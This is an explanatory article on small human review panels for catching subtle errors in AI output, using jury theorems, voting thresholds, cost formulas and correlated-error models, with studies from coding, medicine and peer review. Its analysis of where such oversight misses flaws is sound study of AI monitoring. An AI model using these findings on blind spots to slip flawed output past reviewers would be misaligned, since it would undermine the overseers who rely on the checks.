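# Small human review panels for catching subtle failures in AI output

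## What is a review panel, and what makes a model's failure subtle?

A small human review panel is a group of two to about ten people who judge the same AI output, together with a rule that combines their judgments into one verdict. The output may be an answer to a question, a piece of code, a summary of a patient's record, or the log of a job that a model did on its own. The rule may be a majority vote, or something stricter or looser. For example, a hospital might hold back a draft letter if a single doctor objects. Courts have long relied on the same idea. Its mathematics dates to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how the reliability of a majority verdict changes with the number of people voting.

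The usual alternative to human reviewers is an automated monitor, a model or program that judges outputs. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) compares several of these monitors on AI agents doing clinical tasks: the benchmark's own grader, a checker that applies fixed rules, and large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) acting as judges.

The same two numbers measure how well a reviewer, a panel or a monitor performs. The catch rate is the share of flawed outputs that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it flags. Neither means much alone, since anyone can reach a catch rate of 100% by flagging everything. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are flawed. It doesn't depend on who checks them, but it has a large effect on how many flags are correct.

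In the clinical test, the benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults that the experimenters had inserted, yet it passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. So a checker can have a high average catch rate and still miss every failure of one kind. The rule-based checker flagged 9 (1.5%) of 587 unmodified runs that the grader had accepted. In each of the 9, the agent was right not to place an order, but it had never looked up the laboratory result that would justify that decision.

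During training, developers ask people to rate or compare a model's answers and then adjust the model toward the answers with better ratings, so training can reward errors that raters overlook. Before release, people test the model for usefulness and safety. Small panels are already common at this stage, even if they aren't called panels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, describe the common practice, in which three to five people label each item and the makers of the dataset merge those labels into one before publishing it.

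Review can also happen during everyday use, when a doctor edits a drafted answer or a programmer reads generated code. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "real-time" oversight, in which someone can stop or correct a single output before it does harm, from slower monitoring of a system's aggregate behavior for drift. The panels described here judge single outputs. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, and many reported checking AI output themselves, for example by comparing it with other sources online.

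### What makes a failure subtle

A subtle failure is an error that a competent reviewer often misses on a normal reading. Whether an error is subtle depends on the reader as well as the error, but not on how much harm the error does.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) give an example from code in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had an AI agent write a function to merge overlapping class times in the same room. The code compared two times with "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it also merged classes that ran back to back. The error was one character, and the code ran and passed the supplied checks. One participant in twelve fixed it.

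*Editing with AI* (2025) describes doctors in India correcting a model's answers to questions from cataract patients. Some answers included fasting instructions that are sound for patients under general anesthesia but not for those under local anesthesia.

In factual prose the error can be a matter of sequence. Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, asked 12 people with teaching experience to score videos, one of them about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Its narration placed the copying of DNA in Prophase I, when in fact the copying happens earlier, in the S phase of interphase. All 12 accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. (The narration may well have been a person's work. A model's prose can go wrong in the same way.)

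In all three cases the text reads well, and a reader can spot the fault only by knowing the relevant requirement, type of anesthesia or textbook fact. Sometimes anyone can find the missing fact by checking the source. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". A clinician caught the error by going back to the full record, which showed that the patient had tolerated the lower dose and had not yet had the repeat blood test.

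Omissions are even harder to catch. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, points out that the reviewer has to recognize what is absent, with no wrong sentence to correct. Automated reviewers also seem to find omissions difficult. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. Seven errors escaped every system, and all seven were deletions.

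Some errors are also hard to see because the reviewer would have made them unaided. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI-drafted discharge notes, which found six omissions and one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the invention, and the least experienced left it in. The researchers also checked for the omissions in notes the same physicians had written by hand, and 21 of 36 left out the same item as the AI draft. They took this as a sign that the missing details were minor, which is plausible, but it also means that a physician would have had little reason to notice the gap.

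*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* provides similar evidence from medicine, where the stakes are higher. When the AI displayed a wrong diagnosis, physicians' first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations. Physicians who never saw the AI's suggestion made the same error in 19 of 47, a difference that could be due to chance. The 40% rate among unassisted physicians suggests that doctors could easily have made many of the AI's mistakes on their own.

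### Why the question needs a right answer

Condorcet's result, the first of what are now called jury theorems, concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers. If each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct answer, and the voters' errors are independent, then the chance that a majority is correct rises as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. The theorem applies only if there is a correct answer, though nobody needs to know it at the time of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls such decisions "correctness-apt", and adds that the correct answer must not depend on who votes or how the group combines the votes.

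Once someone has written down what a function should do, there is a fact about whether it merges back-to-back classes, but there is probably no such fact about whether a reply is charming. Pandita and colleagues relay an objection from researchers who study labels for toxicity and hate speech, who say that merging several people's labels into one treats disagreement as noise when it may reflect real differences in viewpoint. That seems right for those questions, and it limits what a panel's verdict can mean there, because a panel has no catch rate if there is no fact about whether an output is flawed.

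But much apparent subjectivity comes from loose wording. The encyclopedia gives the example of elections, where it is often unclear whether voters are supposed to say who would best serve the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. "Is this a good summary?" is ambiguous in the same way, but a panel can work on "Does this summary state anything that the record contradicts?" because its meaning is mostly clear.

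Even when a right answer exists, someone has to supply the reference labels (the answers treated as correct) used to score reviewers, and those labels can be wrong. Experimenters can avoid this problem by using seeded faults, which are known errors they place among the outputs. Most of the evidence on single reviewers comes from experiments of this type.

### How much one reviewer misses

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. The interviewees described accepting work after a glance at the visible result, and several said they noticed only when something broke. One said an AI's citation of a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it".

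In the controlled study, 36 people with at least basic Python skills then each worked on six short programming tasks, with a coding agent writing the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment exposed the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which the checks did not catch. The instructions told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

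Participants fixed the defect in 28 (39%) of the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 for the class-times function to 9 in 12 for a billing function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. It rose with self-rated skill, from 17% for beginners to 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced programmers, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

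In 65 of the 71 cases the participant did more than the compulsory check, so laziness does not explain the misses very well. In 23 of those cases the extra work was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 the participant tested a risk specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence that exposed the defect. Five people looked at that evidence but did not understand what it meant. Another four understood the problem but failed to repair it, so the catch rate is a little higher, at 32 of 71 (45%), if it counts noticing the defect instead of fixing it.

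Participants' confidence was nearly useless as a warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Participants saw their results between the study's two rounds. Their success on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. Time spent on a task was a better indicator of success. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not.

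These were short exercises with seeded faults, which may have been unusually hard to spot. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) partly eases that concern, because it used mistakes that models (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both old by now) had actually made. In the study, 86 programmers judged assertions, which are one-line tests of what a function returns. Half of the assertions were wrong. The programmers caught 49% of the wrong ones and raised false alarms on 26% of the right ones, and their confidence was again about 4 out of 5 either way.

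Dong and colleagues ran a planted-error test on expert assessment rather than code. They used EduPanel, an AI judge that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities (the "panel" is three AI agents). Twelve experts first scored 12 videos on their own, then saw the judge's scores and reasons and rated how far they agreed. The researchers had shifted some of the judge's scores by two points or more, and 26 of these planted errors were valid after screening. They told the experts that the judge could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with its scores.

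If a rating of 1 or 2 out of 5 for agreement counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the judge's correct scores. They did better on larger errors, catching 29% of two-point shifts and 55% of four-point shifts. These figures are averages of the 12 experts' individual results.

The 44% could be too high or too low. The researchers excluded planted errors that could not be verified from the video or on which the experts had no clear consensus, so the remaining errors should have been comparatively easy to catch. But these are rubric scores, and the experts' own blind scores agreed only moderately, so an expert who let a two-point shift pass may have found the score acceptable rather than overlooked an error. A single researcher who had read the AI's comments also set the reference labels, although the experts' ability to tell planted errors from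 correct scores was almost the same under four other ways of setting them.

A more general problem is that errors were common in all of these experiments. Half of the assertions were wrong, and so was the code in two thirds of the programming tasks. Reviewers in ordinary use may go a long time between errors, and their attention may slip. Dissanayake and colleagues found weak evidence of this. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, but catch rates in the 40s could still well be optimistic for everyday checking.

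### A running example

The following figures are illustrative. They are round numbers in the neighborhood of the measured ones, and they do not describe any particular system. A model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are flawed, a base rate of 2%. A reviewer has a catch rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On average, one such reviewer produces this result:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
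|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed outputs | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Sound outputs | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 57 | 943 | 1,000 |

The reviewer finds 8 flawed outputs and wrongly flags 49 sound ones, so only about one flag in seven is right. This is mostly because so few of the outputs are flawed. If 200 of the 1,000 were flawed, the same reviewer would catch 80 and wrongly flag 40, and two flags in three would be right. The 5% false-alarm rate is also somewhat optimistic. At the 10% that Dong and colleagues measured, the reviewer would wrongly flag 98 sound outputs instead of 49.

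Accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's performance here. The reviewer judges 939 of the 1,000 outputs correctly, but someone who approved every output without reading it would get 980 right.

A reviewer who catches 40% of twenty flawed outputs misses twelve, and the case for a panel depends on whether a second reviewer would catch any of those. If any given reviewer has a 40% chance of catching each flawed output, a second reviewer will find some of the twelve. But a second reviewer will find none if the eight flaws already caught are obvious to everyone and the other twelve are obvious to no one.

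## How much does a panel gain if its reviewers err independently?

Suppose for now that reviewers err independently. If an output is flawed, learning that one reviewer missed it doesn't change the chance that another will catch it, and the same goes for false alarms on sound outputs. In the running example, a second reviewer finds 40% of the 12 flawed outputs that the first missed, so together they find 12.8 of the 20. They also wrongly flag about 96 sound outputs, up from 49 with one reviewer. Whether two reviewers are better than one depends on how the panel handles an output that only one of them flags.

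### Condorcet's theorem in numbers

The classic rule is majority voting, and Condorcet's theorem makes its reliability easy to calculate. Write p for each voter's probability of being right, which the theorem requires to be above one half. For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed from k = (n + 1)/2 to k = n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n, and each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. This rises to 83.7% with five reviewers, 87.4% with seven and 90.1% with nine. Going from one reviewer to three adds 8.4 percentage points, while going from seven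 to nine adds only 2.7.

When two reviewers join a panel of three, they can change the verdict only if the original three split two to one. If each reviewer is right 70% of the time, there is a 9.3% chance that two of the original three are wrong and both new reviewers are right, which corrects the verdict. There is a 4.0% chance that two of the original three are right and both new reviewers are wrong, which makes the verdict wrong. A panel of five is therefore right 5.3 percentage points more often than a panel of three. When two reviewers join a panel of any odd size, the ratio of verdicts they correct to verdicts they make wrong is p to 1 − p, where p is the chance that each reviewer is right. Adding a pair therefore helps if p is above one half and does more harm than good if p is below it.

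### Why majority voting lowers the catch rate

The reviewer in the running example judges only 40% of the flawed outputs correctly, too few to meet Condorcet's test. The reviewer's overall accuracy, 939 of the 1,000 outputs, would meet it easily, but nearly all of those 939 are sound outputs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of the competence assumption. Unconditional competence means that a voter is right more than half the time across all cases. Conditional competence means that the voter is right more than half the time whatever the facts are. In a trial, each judge would have to be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Independence has the same two versions, and the version of independence has to match the version of competence. Reviewers who are better on sound outputs than on flawed ones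 can be independent within each group but not across the two combined, because they all tend to be right together on the sound outputs. The calculation therefore has to treat flawed and sound outputs separately. On the flawed ones the reviewers are right less than half the time, so they lack conditional competence.

Three reviewers voting by majority catch a flawed output with probability 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352. That is about 7 of the 20, fewer than the 8 that one reviewer catches alone. Five reviewers catch 6.3 and nine catch 5.3.

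Accuracy alone would not reveal the problem. A majority of three judges about 980 of the 1,000 outputs correctly and a majority of five about 985, compared with 939 for one reviewer. The whole improvement comes from fewer false alarms, which fall from 49 to 7 with three reviewers and to about 1 with five. If the panel kept growing, it would eventually pass every output, sound or flawed, and its accuracy would settle at 98%.

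Marshall, Kurvers and colleagues (2019) derived the general result in *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* for voters who are usually right in one state of the world (say, no predator nearby) and usually wrong in the other. As the group grows, its majority comes closer to being always right in the first state and always wrong in the second, so its overall accuracy approaches the frequency of the first state. That limit can be higher than a single voter's accuracy, as in the running example, or lower. In one of their simulations, the state to be detected was present 70% of the time and both kinds of error were equally bad. Individuals did best by saying "yes" very readily, but large groups voting by majority were less accurate than a single member.

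### Other thresholds

A majority is only one possible flagging threshold. Under a k-of-n rule, the panel counts an output as flawed if at least k of its n reviewers flag it. The formula is the same as Condorcet's, except that the sum starts at k instead of at a majority, and it has to be worked out twice. Putting in the reviewers' catch rate for p gives the panel's catch rate, and putting in their false-alarm rate gives the panel's false-alarm rate. The simplest case is the any-of-n rule, where a single flag is enough. The panel then misses a flawed output only if every reviewer misses it, so three reviewers have a catch rate of 1 − 0.6³, or 78.4%. (That this equals the earlier figure for a majority of 70% reviewers is a coincidence.)

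These are the averages for the running example:

| Rule | Flawed outputs caught (of 20) | Sound outputs wrongly flagged (of 980) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8.0 | 49 | 14% |
| Any of three | 15.7 | 140 | 10% |
| Two of three | 7.0 | 7 | 50% |
| Three of three | 1.3 | 0.1 | 91% |
| Two of four | 10.5 | 14 | 43% |
| Any of five | 18.4 | 222 | 8% |
| Two of five | 13.3 | 22 | 37% |
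| Three of five | 6.3 | 1 | 85% |
| Three of ten | 16.7 | 11 | 60% |

The two-of-five rule beats a single reviewer on both counts, with 13.3 catches instead of 8 and 22 false alarms instead of 49. A panel needs at least four reviewers to do this, whatever threshold it uses. With three reviewers, the any-of-three rule catches more flaws but raises many more false alarms, while the two-of-three rule reduces false alarms but catches slightly fewer flaws.

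Five reviewers make 5,000 judgments where one makes 1,000, so the panel catches one more flaw for roughly every 760 extra judgments. The panel also raises 27 fewer false alarms, which saves some work, but the extra reading is unlikely to be worthwhile unless the flaws are serious.

A threshold that works for one set of reviewers can also be wrong for another. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, about what Dong and colleagues measured among their experts, requiring two of five reviewers to flag an output still catches more failures than one reviewer and raises fewer false alarms, though its advantage on false alarms is smaller (80 against 98). The programmers whom Kaufman and colleagues tested caught 49% of wrong assertions and raised false alarms on 26% of right ones. If five of them worked independently, the two-of-five rule would catch 80% of wrong assertions, but false alarms would rise to 39%.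 A simple majority would suit them better if false alarms are the main worry. It would catch 48%, almost the same as one programmer, and cut false alarms to 11%.

### Setting the threshold by cost

The best rule depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so the table alone doesn't settle it. The calculation starts from the odds that an output is flawed before review, which are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Each reviewer's judgment multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, the rate of that judgment on flawed outputs divided by its rate on sound ones. Reviewers flag 40% of flawed outputs and 5% of sound ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 8. They pass 60% of flawed outputs and 95% of sound ones, so a pass multiplies the odds by about 0.63. If the reviewers err independently, the starting odds can be multiplied by each reviewer's ratio in turn.

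For example, if one of three reviewers flags an output, the odds are 1/49 × 8 × 0.63 × 0.63, or about 0.065, which is a probability of 6%. The other cases work in the same way:

| Number of flags | Probability of a flaw, panel of three | Probability of a flaw, panel of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | 6% | 3% |
| 2 | 45% | 25% |
| 3 | 91% | 81% |
| 4 | | 98% |
| 5 | | 99.9% |

The jump from 6% to 45% is large because a second flag multiplies the odds by 8 and also replaces a pass, so the odds rise by a factor of almost 13. The same number of flags is weaker evidence in a larger panel, because more reviewers passed the output.

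Suppose a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, in any unit. If the probability of a flaw is q, passing the output has an expected cost of q × M and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F. The panel should therefore flag the output when the odds of a flaw exceed F/M. Writing c for the catch rate, f for the false-alarm rate and b for the base rate, and taking logarithms, this means flagging when the number of flags is greater than

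[ ln((1 − b)/b) + ln(F/M) + n × ln((1 − f)/(1 − c)) ] ÷ ln( c(1 − f) / (f(1 − c)) ).

With three reviewers, one flag is enough if a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If the ratio is between about 1.2 and 15, the panel should require two flags. With five reviewers, one flag is enough only if the ratio is above about 38, and two flags is the right threshold from about 3 to 38.

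If a missed flaw counts as 10 units and a false alarm as one, releasing all 1,000 outputs without review gives a total loss of 200 units. One reviewer reduces the loss to 169, and the two-of-five rule reduces it to 90. The any-of-five rule raises it to 237 because its 222 false alarms outweigh the flaws it catches. If a missed flaw counts as 50 units, the any-of-five rule has the lowest loss at 299, compared with 359 for the two-of-five rule and 649 for one reviewer. These figures exclude the reviewers' time.

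The best threshold depends as much on the base rate of flaws as on the consequences of each kind of error. If 200 of the 1,000 outputs were flawed instead of 20, an output with one flag from a panel of three would have a 44% chance of being flawed, almost the same as an output with two flags at the lower rate. A panel that moves from an error-prone model to a better one should probably raise its threshold, provided its reviewers keep judging the same way.

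Marshall and colleagues credit Ben-Yashar and Nitzan with solving, in 1997, the general problem of which voting rule is best. The solution covers members of unequal skill, whose votes should carry unequal weight. But Marshall and colleagues point out that it treats the members' catch and false-alarm rates as fixed, although people adjust them to the circumstances.

### What research on quorums adds

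Biologists call a threshold of this kind a quorum, and much of the theory comes from their work on how groups of animals decide whether to flee. *Bigger groups make better decisions* (Olson, 2013) summarizes a model and experiment by Max Wolf and colleagues from the same year. In the model, each member of a group privately decides whether a predator is present, and the whole group acts on "yes" if the share of yes votes reaches the quorum. Each member says "yes" to 60% of real predators and 30% of harmless scenes, but a group of 65 is nearly always right.

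A small panel has far fewer than sixty-five members, and these voters are an easy case because a simple majority already works for them. Five of them voting by majority would catch 68% of predators and raise false alarms 16% of the time. The more useful result is that a very large group reduces both kinds of error only if the quorum, as a share of the group, lies between the members' false-alarm rate and their catch rate.

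This is because, in a very large group, the share of members who say "yes" will be close to the catch rate if there is a predator and close to the false-alarm rate if there is not. Any quorum between those two rates can distinguish the cases. In the running example, the false-alarm rate is 5% and the catch rate is 40%, so a majority quorum is too high.

For a panel of two to ten people, the range is only a rough guide. A quorum of 35% is within the range, but in a panel of three it requires two flags, which catches fewer flaws than a single reviewer would. Requiring two flags in a panel of four catches more flaws than a single reviewer and raises fewer false alarms, even though that quorum, 50%, is outside the range. Marshall and colleagues state the condition for sufficiently large groups, and note that small groups would gain more from calculating the quorum exactly than from choosing one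 within the range. The cost formula above can be used to calculate it. As the panel grows, costs and the base rate matter less, and the best quorum for the running example approaches 18% of the panel whatever the costs are.

Wolf and colleagues also had people look at pictures and decide whether a predator was there. Olson reports that each group's measured quorum fell between its members' two rates, and concludes that humans appear to be adapted to use such quorums. That seems a strong conclusion to draw from this result, because the range between the two rates can be wide, and a group's quorum could fall inside it without fine adjustment.

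Marshall and colleagues also ask how each member should decide when to say "yes". They use signal detection theory, which treats a judgment as a reading on a noisy scale. Flawed outputs tend to look worse than sound ones, but some sound outputs look worse than some flawed ones. A reviewer says "yes", flagging the output, when it looks worse than their personal threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws but raises more false alarms. Lone reviewers can choose their threshold, but to reduce both missed flaws and false alarms they must get better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones.

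Marshall and colleagues find that a group should typically use a quorum below one half when the thing to be detected is rare or false alarms are expensive. In the cost formula, both of those conditions raise the threshold. The two results are compatible because Marshall and colleagues let reviewers adjust to the conditions, while the cost formula holds their behavior fixed and changes only the panel's threshold. If flaws are rare and false alarms expensive, a sensible reviewer flags only what looks clearly wrong. Each flag is then strong evidence, but most flaws get few flags, so a panel that requires a majority will miss them.

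A panel can adjust either each reviewer's personal bar for flagging an output or the threshold for how many flags are needed. If readings of flawed and sound outputs follow bell curves of equal spread, as is usually assumed, the reviewer in the running example has set a fairly high bar. With a lower bar, the same person might catch 65% of the flawed outputs and wrongly flag 16% of the sound ones. Working alone, this reviewer would catch 13 of the 20 flawed outputs and raise 155 false alarms. The two-of-five rule with stricter reviewers catches about the same number and raises only 22 false alarms, so a panel gains more than one reviewer could by being more suspicious. If all five reviewers were lenient, a simple majority would catch 15.4 flawed outputs and raise 30 false alarms, so majority voting is a reasonable rule for a panel whose members flag freely.

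Radiologists show the same pattern in practice. *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making* pooled their judgments under three rules, and under each one, larger groups found more true positives and raised fewer false ones, and the pooled verdict beat the best radiologist in the group. The improvement leveled off at about nine radiologists, though much smaller groups already gained substantially. These were real people's errors, which may not have been independent, so the result is better evidence for small panels than the arithmetic above.

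An older experiment counts against panels that flag an output only when nearly everyone objects. In *Group Performance Depends on the Majority Rule*, groups of five or seven people voted on whether a noisy display contained a signal. They did best under a simple majority and worse as the required share of votes rose, for example to two thirds or three quarters. The experiment compared a simple majority only with stricter rules, so it gives no reason to prefer a majority to a lower threshold like two of five.

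### Jury theorems for peer review

Academic journals have long relied on very small panels, usually an editor and one to three referees. In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) use Condorcet's theorem to argue that open review, in which anyone can post a public assessment of a paper, would sort good papers from bad ones more reliably. When a journal rejects a paper today, the next journal normally starts over with new referees and ignores the old reports. Public reviews would accumulate, so each paper would end up with more of them for the same total effort. A majority becomes more reliable under the theorem as reviewers are added, and Arvan, Bright and Heesen argue that even an increase from three reviews to five would improve reliability.

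They also prove a version for numerical scores. If reviewers' scores scatter independently around a paper's true quality, the variance of the average score is the variance of a single score divided by the number of reviewers. Using five reviewers instead of three therefore cuts the variance by 40%. This version doesn't require anyone to be right more than half the time, which makes it look more promising for subtle failures, but it does require the scores to be right on average. If most reviewers overlook a fault, they will score the paper too high, and averaging more of their scores will only make the panel more consistently wrong.

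Both versions assume that reviewers are competent, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Arvan and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that if reviewers were no better than chance, the existing system would make no sense either. That is a fair reply to someone who defends journals, but reviewers can be better than chance at telling good work from bad without being right more than half the time about each kind. The reviewers in the running example do much better than chance, flagging flawed outputs eight times as often as sound ones, and majority voting still lowers their catch rate.

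Arvan and colleagues cite a study in which referees agreed barely more often than chance, and they translate this into a probability of being right that is barely above one half. They use it to argue that the referees whom journals choose can't be much better than anyone else. At that accuracy, the theorem also predicts very little gain from a panel. If each reviewer is right 51% of the time, a majority of three is right 51.5% of the time and a majority of five 51.9%. Low agreement also can't show whether reviewers are right more or less than half the time, because two independent reviewers who are each right 49% of the time agree exactly as often as two who are each right 51% of the time.

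Arvan and colleagues also cite a study in which researchers resubmitted twelve published psychology papers to the journals that had already published them. Nine went to review unrecognized, and the journals rejected eight of those, often citing serious flaws in method. But if the papers were good, the referees were usually wrong about them, and a larger group of similar referees voting by majority would have rejected them even more reliably. Arvan and colleagues reply, in effect, that a larger group would not be similar. They suspect that journals pick established specialists who favor the status quo, whereas a broader crowd would have differing biases that cancel out. They admit that nobody has measured how reliable crowd reviewers are, and that their overall argument would fail if journals' referees turned out to be clearly better, although giving more weight to better reviewers might save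 part of it.

Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, disputes the idea that reviewers' biases cancel. In Muller's model, established members of a field favor work consistent with their own, so the probability that a revolutionary paper gets published falls toward zero as the number of reviewers grows. The model shows that a crowd can be competent on ordinary papers and still become steadily worse, as it grows, on the unusual ones that matter most. This doesn't refute Condorcet's theorem, because the model breaks the theorem's assumptions. Muller also objects that Arvan and colleagues appeal to the benefits of diversity without representing diversity in their formal model.

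Subtle failures in AI output may well be like those unusual papers. A catch rate of 40% is an average over flaws that range from easy to hard to catch. In the coding study by Dissanayake and colleagues, 9 in 12 participants fixed the billing error but only 1 in 12 fixed the class-times error. If five independent reviewers had those chances of noticing each defect, a majority of them would catch the billing error 90% of the time and the class-times error 0.5% of the time. If a catch by any one of the five were enough, the figures would be 99.9% and 35%.

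## What is left of the gain when reviewers make the same mistakes?

Real reviewers don't err independently. Some flaws are harder to see than others, and a flaw that one person overlooks is more likely than average to escape the next person too. Error correlation measures how strong this tendency is. To calculate it, give each reviewer a score of 1 on every item they judge wrongly and 0 on every item they judge correctly, then take the ordinary correlation between two reviewers' scores. If each reviewer is wrong on a share e of the items, and both are wrong at once on a share b, the correlation is

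ρ = (b − e²) ÷ (e × (1 − e)).

The correlation between two reviewers' errors is 0 if they are wrong together only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they are always wrong on the same items. In the running example, each reviewer misses 60% of the flawed outputs, so two independent reviewers would both miss 36%. If both instead miss 48%, the correlation on flawed outputs is 0.5, and together they find 10.4 of the 20 flaws instead of 12.8.

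### The effective number of reviewers

Suppose that n reviewers have the same error rate and that every pair has the same error correlation ρ. Write v for the variance of one reviewer's error score. The variance of the sum of all n scores is nv + n(n − 1)ρv, where the second term comes from the covariances between reviewers. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average score:

(v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

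For m independent reviewers the variance would be v ÷ m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of reviewers, which is the number of independent reviewers who would carry as much information as the actual panel:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The effective number of independent reviewers is 1 ÷ (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), where n is the panel size and ρ is the error correlation. As the panel grows, (1 − ρ)/n approaches zero and the effective number approaches 1/ρ. If the error correlation is 0.2, a thousand reviewers provide slightly less information than five independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied this problem for sources that estimate a quantity in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, and described the upper bounds as "remarkably low".

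| Error correlation | 2 reviewers | 3 reviewers | 5 reviewers | 9 reviewers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

At a correlation of 0.2, the third reviewer adds the equivalent of 0.48 of an independent reviewer, the fifth adds 0.28 and the ninth adds 0.13. At 0.4, the figures are 0.24, 0.10 and 0.04. The ninth reviewer still has to read all 1,000 outputs, so large panels of similar people are a poor use of time.

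The correlation in the formula has to be between reviewers' errors. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) model the correlation between experts' judgments instead. They cite studies that found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 between economic modelers, and conclude that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile. But good judges agree partly because they tend to be right. Two perfect reviewers would have perfectly correlated judgments and no errors. Using 0.8 as the error correlation would therefore make most expert panels look worse than they are.

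Broomell and Budescu also describe a 1978 result by Robin Hogarth that is more useful for choosing a panel. Adding an expert who lowers the group's average correlation can help the group more than adding one who is individually better. By the same reasoning, a third reviewer who is somewhat weaker than the other two but misses different things may be the better choice.

### Flaws that nobody sees

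The formula treats every flaw as equally likely to be caught. Now suppose that ten of the 20 flawed outputs in the running example have visible flaws, which each reviewer catches 80% of the time, independently of the other reviewers. The other ten have flaws that no reviewer can see. The average catch rate is still 40%, and one reviewer still finds 8 of the 20 on average.

| Rule | Flaws caught if errors are independent | Flaws caught if half are invisible |
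|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Any of three | 15.7 | 9.9 |
| Two of three | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Any of five | 18.4 | 10.0 |
| Two of five | 13.3 | 9.9 |
| Three of five | 6.3 | 9.4 |
| Three of ten | 16.7 | 10.0 |

Under the any-of-five rule, the panel now finds 10 flaws instead of 18.4, and a panel of a hundred would also find 10. Majority voting does better than before because reviewers flag the same ten outputs, so more of those outputs reach the threshold. In general, shared misses hurt panels that act on a few flags and help panels that require many.

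This changes the best threshold. If a missed flaw counts as 50 units and a false alarm as one, the any-of-five rule had a loss of 299 under independence, the lowest of any threshold for a panel of five. With half the flaws invisible, its loss is 722, worse than a single reviewer's 649, because the panel still raises 222 false alarms but catches only two more flaws than the single reviewer. If a missed flaw counts as 10 units, requiring three flags out of five now gives a lower loss than requiring two (107 against 123).

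When reviewers miss the same flaws, a unanimous pass is also much weaker evidence that an output is sound. If five independent reviewers all pass an output, the chance that it is flawed falls from 2% to 0.2%, but if half the flaws are invisible to every reviewer, it falls only to 1.3%.

Reviewers can share false alarms too. Suppose that 98 of the 980 sound outputs look suspicious, that each reviewer flags each of these half the time, and that nobody flags the rest. Each reviewer's false-alarm rate is still 5%, but the two-of-five rule now produces about 80 false alarms instead of 22, more than a single reviewer's 49. This rule looked best for five reviewers under independence. But if half the flaws are invisible as well, its loss at 10 units per missed flaw is about 180, compared with 169 for one person working alone.

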